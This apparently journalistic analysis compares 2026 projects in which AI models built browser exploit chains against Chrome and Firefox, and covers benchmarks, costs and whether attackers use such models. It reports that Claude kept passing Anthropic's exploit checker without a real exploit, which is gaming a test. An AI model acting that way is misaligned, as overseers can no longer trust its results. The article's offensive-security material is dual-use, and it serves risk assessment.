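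| Project | Date in 2026 | Model | Bugs | Barriers crossed | Human share | Time | Cost or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Firefox | Published 6 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown until the same model found them | None; the test had no sandbox | Set-up and hints about where to look | Unclear | About $4,000 for several hundred attempts |
| Hacktron, Chrome inside Discord | Published 15 April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Already fixed | V8 sandbox; there was no process sandbox | About 20 hours | One week | $2,283 |
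| Calif, Chrome on Windows | March to June | Gemini, Claude and Codex | Unknown | V8 sandbox, then from the renderer into another restricted process | Three part-time researchers | Three months | $117,000 reward |
| Hacktron, Chrome 149 | July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Already fixed | V8 sandbox | "Limited nudges" | Three days | $1,597 |
| XBOW, Chrome on Windows | 2–7 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | V8 sandbox and process sandbox | One specialist, with some help | Six days, after earlier work | About $40,000; $250,000 reward |
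| Anthropic, Chrome on macOS | Published 27 October | Unreleased Claude model | Unknown | V8 sandbox and process sandbox | Little, according to Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |

### From two exploits to 181

In early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding browser bugs than at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. The researchers then asked it to write exploits for the bugs it had reported, and after several hundred attempts it had succeeded with two of them.

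Even those two exploits were crude, and Claude was attacking a cut-down copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that would have contained the damage in the real browser. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a companion article about one of the two, says that this bug may have been unusually easy to exploit. The researchers gave Claude about 350 chances, and five other Claude models failed the same test. They also had to tighten the program that checked the results several times, because Claude kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit.

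A month later, Anthropic reran the test with Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026). Anthropic's researchers said they had not trained it specifically to write exploits. They attributed the improvement to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests other companies' models would improve in the same way.

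*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a browser exploit built with Mythos Preview that combined four bugs and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. So XBOW's August chain was not the first browser escape built with AI. It was more unusual in using a model that OpenAI sold to the public, though perhaps with vetted access, and in having Google's payment as outside confirmation.

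### Hacktron's two attempts

Hacktron, a security company, set two similar tasks about three months apart. In April its chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati (named in Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*), used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Chrome inside the chat app Discord. That copy was nine major versions out of date. Discord's main window also ran without a process sandbox, so two bugs were enough to open Calculator.

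Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting Claude unstuck, mostly through supervision such as noticing when it was repeating itself and ending unproductive sessions. Pedhapati did not explain V8 or exploitation techniques to it. Hacktron acknowledged that a real attacker would also have needed a separate flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

In July, Hacktron tried newer models on a more recent browser, Chrome 149. It gave them V8's source code and asked them to study the engine's recent security fixes. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Ultra" setting opened Calculator after three days. Sol used 74 sub-agents, which by Hacktron's estimate did roughly 70% of the investigation. Hacktron ended two other runs, one with xAI's Grok 4.5 and one with Sol at its "Medium" setting, because they had stopped making progress.

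The successful run cost 30% less than the April run, took less than half the time and needed much less help, against a newer version of Chrome. That is a big improvement in three months, but with only one run on each side, luck may account for some of it. Sol also failed at the lower setting, so performance depends on the setting as well as the model.

Hacktron calls the July result a "full Chrome chain" in one place and a "full renderer exploit" in another. The second description is more accurate, because none of the stages Hacktron lists escapes the process sandbox. That sandbox would normally have stopped Calculator from opening, so the test presumably ran without it.

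XBOW's campaign cost about 25 times as much as Hacktron's with the same family of model, partly because XBOW had to find its own bugs, get through one more barrier and prepare spare routes. Hacktron's agents could use Google's fixes to locate the bugs, so their result does not show that anyone can now build a full chain for $1,600.

### Calif's longer route

Calif's project is the one in the table most like XBOW's in how people and AI worked together. Its three researchers used several models to find five previously unknown bugs. Their exploit chain starts in V8 and ends in Chrome's GPU process, which handles graphics and has more rights than a renderer but is still restricted. It is therefore not a full chain in the sense that XBOW's is, which may be one reason it earned less.

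The researchers directed most of the work. Calif says that choosing what information to give the AI was the decisive factor in finding the bugs. For the GPU bugs, the team asked Gemini for a shortlist of candidates and then argued through them one by one. Later, Claude tried many strategies for moving the exploit from a test program into the real browser, but they all failed. It solved the problem immediately after a researcher gave it one short hint.

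The AI was better at tedious work. Claude and Codex spent many rounds making the exploit more reliable, with very little guidance. In one case, Claude supplied a mathematical result that the researchers had not known they needed. Calif concludes that neither the researchers nor the AI could have done the project alone.

Quang Luong, who found all the bugs, had "virtually no background in browser research" beforehand. His case is the best published evidence on whether such work still requires a browser specialist, and it suggests the requirement is weakening. But Luong was a security researcher with two experienced colleagues, so his success doesn't show that a beginner with access to the model could do the same.

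The contrast between Calif's three months and XBOW's six days is smaller than it looks, because the six days were for XBOW's second chain. XBOW's first chain took two months, and Calif has not published a second. Calif also had a working demonstration on Windows by early May, about two months after finding its first bug at the beginning of March. It spent part of the remaining time raising the exploit's reliability to about 100%, which matters more for an attack than for a recorded demonstration.

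### The makers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported browser chains built with stronger models than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, its Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a "hardened browser" and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI didn't name the browser. It counted the result towards its decision that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Sol had not reached.

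OpenAI describes these tests as "expert-led", so it is unclear how much the experts contributed. The tests also used a version of the model without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. At its release, Astra would refuse to write even a proof of concept for a vulnerability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic published its Chrome chain on 27 October, as one of five attacks on widely used software. An unreleased Claude model used two bugs to take control of the renderer and two more to escape it, and Calculator opened on a Mac a few seconds after the page loaded. The headlines of Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* and RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* give the time the finished attack takes to run. The research behind the five attacks took several months and used many agents in parallel.

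The chain came from a large stock of bugs. Kumari reports that the 62 Chrome vulnerabilities Anthropic found included 13 sandbox escapes and 21 flaws that could help an attacker take over the renderer. A team with that many bugs can choose ones that work well together and replace any that turn out to be duplicates. XBOW seems to have had only a few spares.

Anthropic says it gave the model only brief initial instructions and that people intervened little. Punto Informatico points out that Anthropic doesn't explain what its researchers did at each step. Google's release notes credit Anthropic's researchers and Claude for some of the fixes, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). These credits are good evidence that the bugs were real, but Google could not confirm how independently Claude had worked.

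The publication date also doesn't reliably show when the work was done. Anthropic's policy gives software makers 90 days to fix a bug, then another 45 days before it publishes the details. Some of the work could therefore date from the summer, when XBOW was building its own chain, and the last two rows of the table may describe what AI could do at about the same time.

### A standard test

Comparing models properly requires giving them the same bugs and conditions, as *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does with V8. The paper criticizes earlier tests for counting a crash as a successful exploit. Causing a crash is usually easier than turning the error into reliable control, so a test that stops at the crash cannot show where a model gets stuck.

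Their benchmark contains 41 V8 bugs, all fixed and reported in 2024 or later. According to Epoch AI, a program checks for 16 signs of progress on each bug, grouped into five tiers. A model first reaches the faulty code, then causes a crash, builds the tools that an exploit needs and finally runs code of its choice. The test excludes Chrome's process sandbox, so a perfect score would correspond roughly to the first two of XBOW's three stages, without the work of finding the bugs.

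The security company Bugcrowd presented the first results in June. With occasional human hints, Mythos reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 bugs and averaged 9.90 out of 16, while GPT-5.5 reached it on two and averaged 5.51. No other model reached the top tier. Without hints, Mythos still averaged 9.55, according to The Decoder, while GPT-5.5 fell to 4.30.

The graded scale showed where GPT-5.5 was weak. The model got past the V8 sandbox about half the time, according to Bugcrowd, but rarely managed the last step. Epoch AI found that older tests had hidden the gap between the two models because both already scored close to the maximum.

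Those figures are now out of date. By September, OpenAI was reporting 78.5% for Sol, 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 100% for Astra. Mythos's June average is equivalent to about 62%, if OpenAI calculated its percentages the same way.

A perfect score may partly reflect what a model learned in training, because the bugs and their fixes had been public for a long time. To address this, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 bugs that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI describes the new scores as rates of running code, so they may be stricter than the original ones, and the newer bugs may also have been harder. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that the earlier scores overstated how well the models would handle unfamiliar bugs.

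Sol scored only 5.5% on the benchmark, but XBOW used it that same summer to exploit a new V8 bug. These results are compatible because a model that fails on most bugs can still be very useful to someone who needs only one. A benchmark assigns the bug, whereas XBOW could look for a promising one and drop the others. XBOW also had about $40,000 to spend and a specialist who could redirect the agents.

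While working on the 20 bugs it was assigned, Astra discovered two that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit chain.

### How strong is the trend?

The best evidence of progress comes from repeated tests by different organisations, all of which showed large gains. On the same Firefox bugs, Anthropic's models went from two exploits to 181 in about a month. Hacktron needed much less human help in July than in April. On OpenAI's recent V8 bugs, Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol.

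The table as a whole doesn't show how fast AI is improving. Calif took three months and XBOW took six days, but they had different people, models and budgets, and XBOW had already built one chain. The difference in time therefore doesn't mean that AI became fifteen times faster over the summer.

Unreported failures also limit the comparison. Anthropic published its failed attempts in March and Hacktron named the runs it stopped, but other teams may not have reported theirs. If ten teams had each spent $40,000 on Chrome in August and nine had failed, the public record could look exactly as it does now. The published projects therefore show what is possible with AI but are much less informative about how often it works.

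The companies that sell the models also supplied many of the numbers. ExploitBench measured Mythos Preview in collaboration with Anthropic, and OpenAI produced its own scores for Astra. Both companies benefit when their models look powerful, though a reputation for helping hackers brings them trouble with governments.

### Is exploit development finished as a craft?

Hacktron concluded from its July test that exploit development is "dead" for anyone who can afford enough computing power. It reasoned that the work has a clear start, a clear goal and many steps in between that a program can check. A model can therefore do most of the job by trying thousands of variations, discarding the failures and continuing from whatever worked.

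This fits the evidence quite well for known bugs. Calif also found that AI excelled at repetitive tuning, and Anthropic's researchers found in March that models do better with an automatic check on their work. But Hacktron's test didn't involve choosing where to look, because Google's fixes had already revealed that. No simple program can check whether an unexplored part of Chrome deserves two days of attention. More computing power didn't always help either, since Sol at its Medium setting kept returning to approaches that had already failed.

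Calif expects the strongest researchers to be those who know how to direct powerful AI. That view is more persuasive for now, and XBOW's project is a good example of it. But it could soon be outdated, because Calif did its work with models from the spring, and OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step.

"I don't want to oversell anything here," ExploitBench co-author David Brumley said in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine. His team had tested one sophisticated program that people have audited for years, and he said the results might not carry over to something like a web application.

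The warning makes sense because Chrome is in some ways a convenient target for AI, even though most web applications are far easier to attack. Chrome's source code and years of past fixes are public, and an agent can run as many private copies of the browser as it needs. Someone attacking a company's website may have none of these advantages, and each failed attempt could alert the company.

Since June, researchers have tested other kinds of software directly. Anthropic's October attacks included one that gave full control of certain Linux servers over a network, while the Windows attack could only crash a server. In December, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* described a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network. Astra and its successor succeeded in every uninterrupted run, though a set-up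 error had given them more access than the researchers intended. Sol never succeeded. These separate tests show that AI's abilities extend well beyond browsers, but results for one kind of target remain a weak guide to results for another.

### Do attackers already work at this pace?

XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, says attackers use AI to build exploits, but there appears to be no public report of a criminal group or intelligence service building a full browser chain this way. RBC-Ukraine also reports no evidence that anyone has used Anthropic's October exploits in real attacks.

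The most obvious candidate for comparison is BlueMoon, the exploit kit that espionage groups used against Chrome in late August. Playtech compares XBOW's chain with BlueMoon but doesn't say that AI helped build the kit. The kit's exploit appeared soon after Google's public fix. Its developers could have used AI to work that quickly, but a good specialist could also have done so without it.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attackers are not using AI in this way. Investigators who catch an exploit usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and spies try to use their best exploits rarely. Zvi Mowshowitz is right that the "good guys" found the bugs this time, but the researchers who report bugs are the ones who publish, so a list of published projects would look the same if attackers had several such chains.

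Attackers may not need unknown bugs. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) attribute a large part of the real-world harm to n-days, which are bugs that are already publicly known. Hacktron's cheaper tests may therefore be a better warning for ordinary users than XBOW's chain. In at least one case, according to Hacktron, a researcher used Claude to write an exploit for a fixed Chrome bug and tried it against PostHog, a live service that was running an old version of Chromium.

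Another case provides a little more evidence about attackers. In October, Calif disclosed php2shell, a pair of critical flaws that a researcher had found with Sol in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The details were public and millions of servers were potentially vulnerable, so attackers with capable AI had a good opportunity. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports a lot of scanning and many attempted attacks, but no convincing public evidence of large-scale exploitation by 26 October.

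Hacktron suggests two reasons. First, breaking into a computer is easier than making money from it, and criminals risk prison. Second, the companies that sell the best models monitor their customers, which pushes attackers towards weaker models they can download and run themselves. In Hacktron's experience, downloadable models needed constant help with Chrome exploit chains and almost never produced a reliable exploit.

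To test the second explanation, Hacktron gave five models a working php2shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours at a cost of $100, and Sol succeeded in just over six hours at a cost of $131. The other three, all downloadable models, failed after at least 18 hours each. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, used about $120 of computing and never completed the first step.

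This was a small test on a web server, so it is weak evidence of how the same models would do on browsers, but it makes Hacktron's explanation more plausible. The UK AI Security Institute likewise sees important barriers between what a model does in a test and what a real attacker can do with it, including the makers' safeguards and the security teams watching the target.

If attackers have been held back partly by the weakness of downloadable models, that protection may not last long. The human help needed in Hacktron's own tests fell from 20 hours to a few nudges in three months. Once a downloadable model reaches Sol's level, an attacker could run it privately, and no company could monitor the work or close the account.
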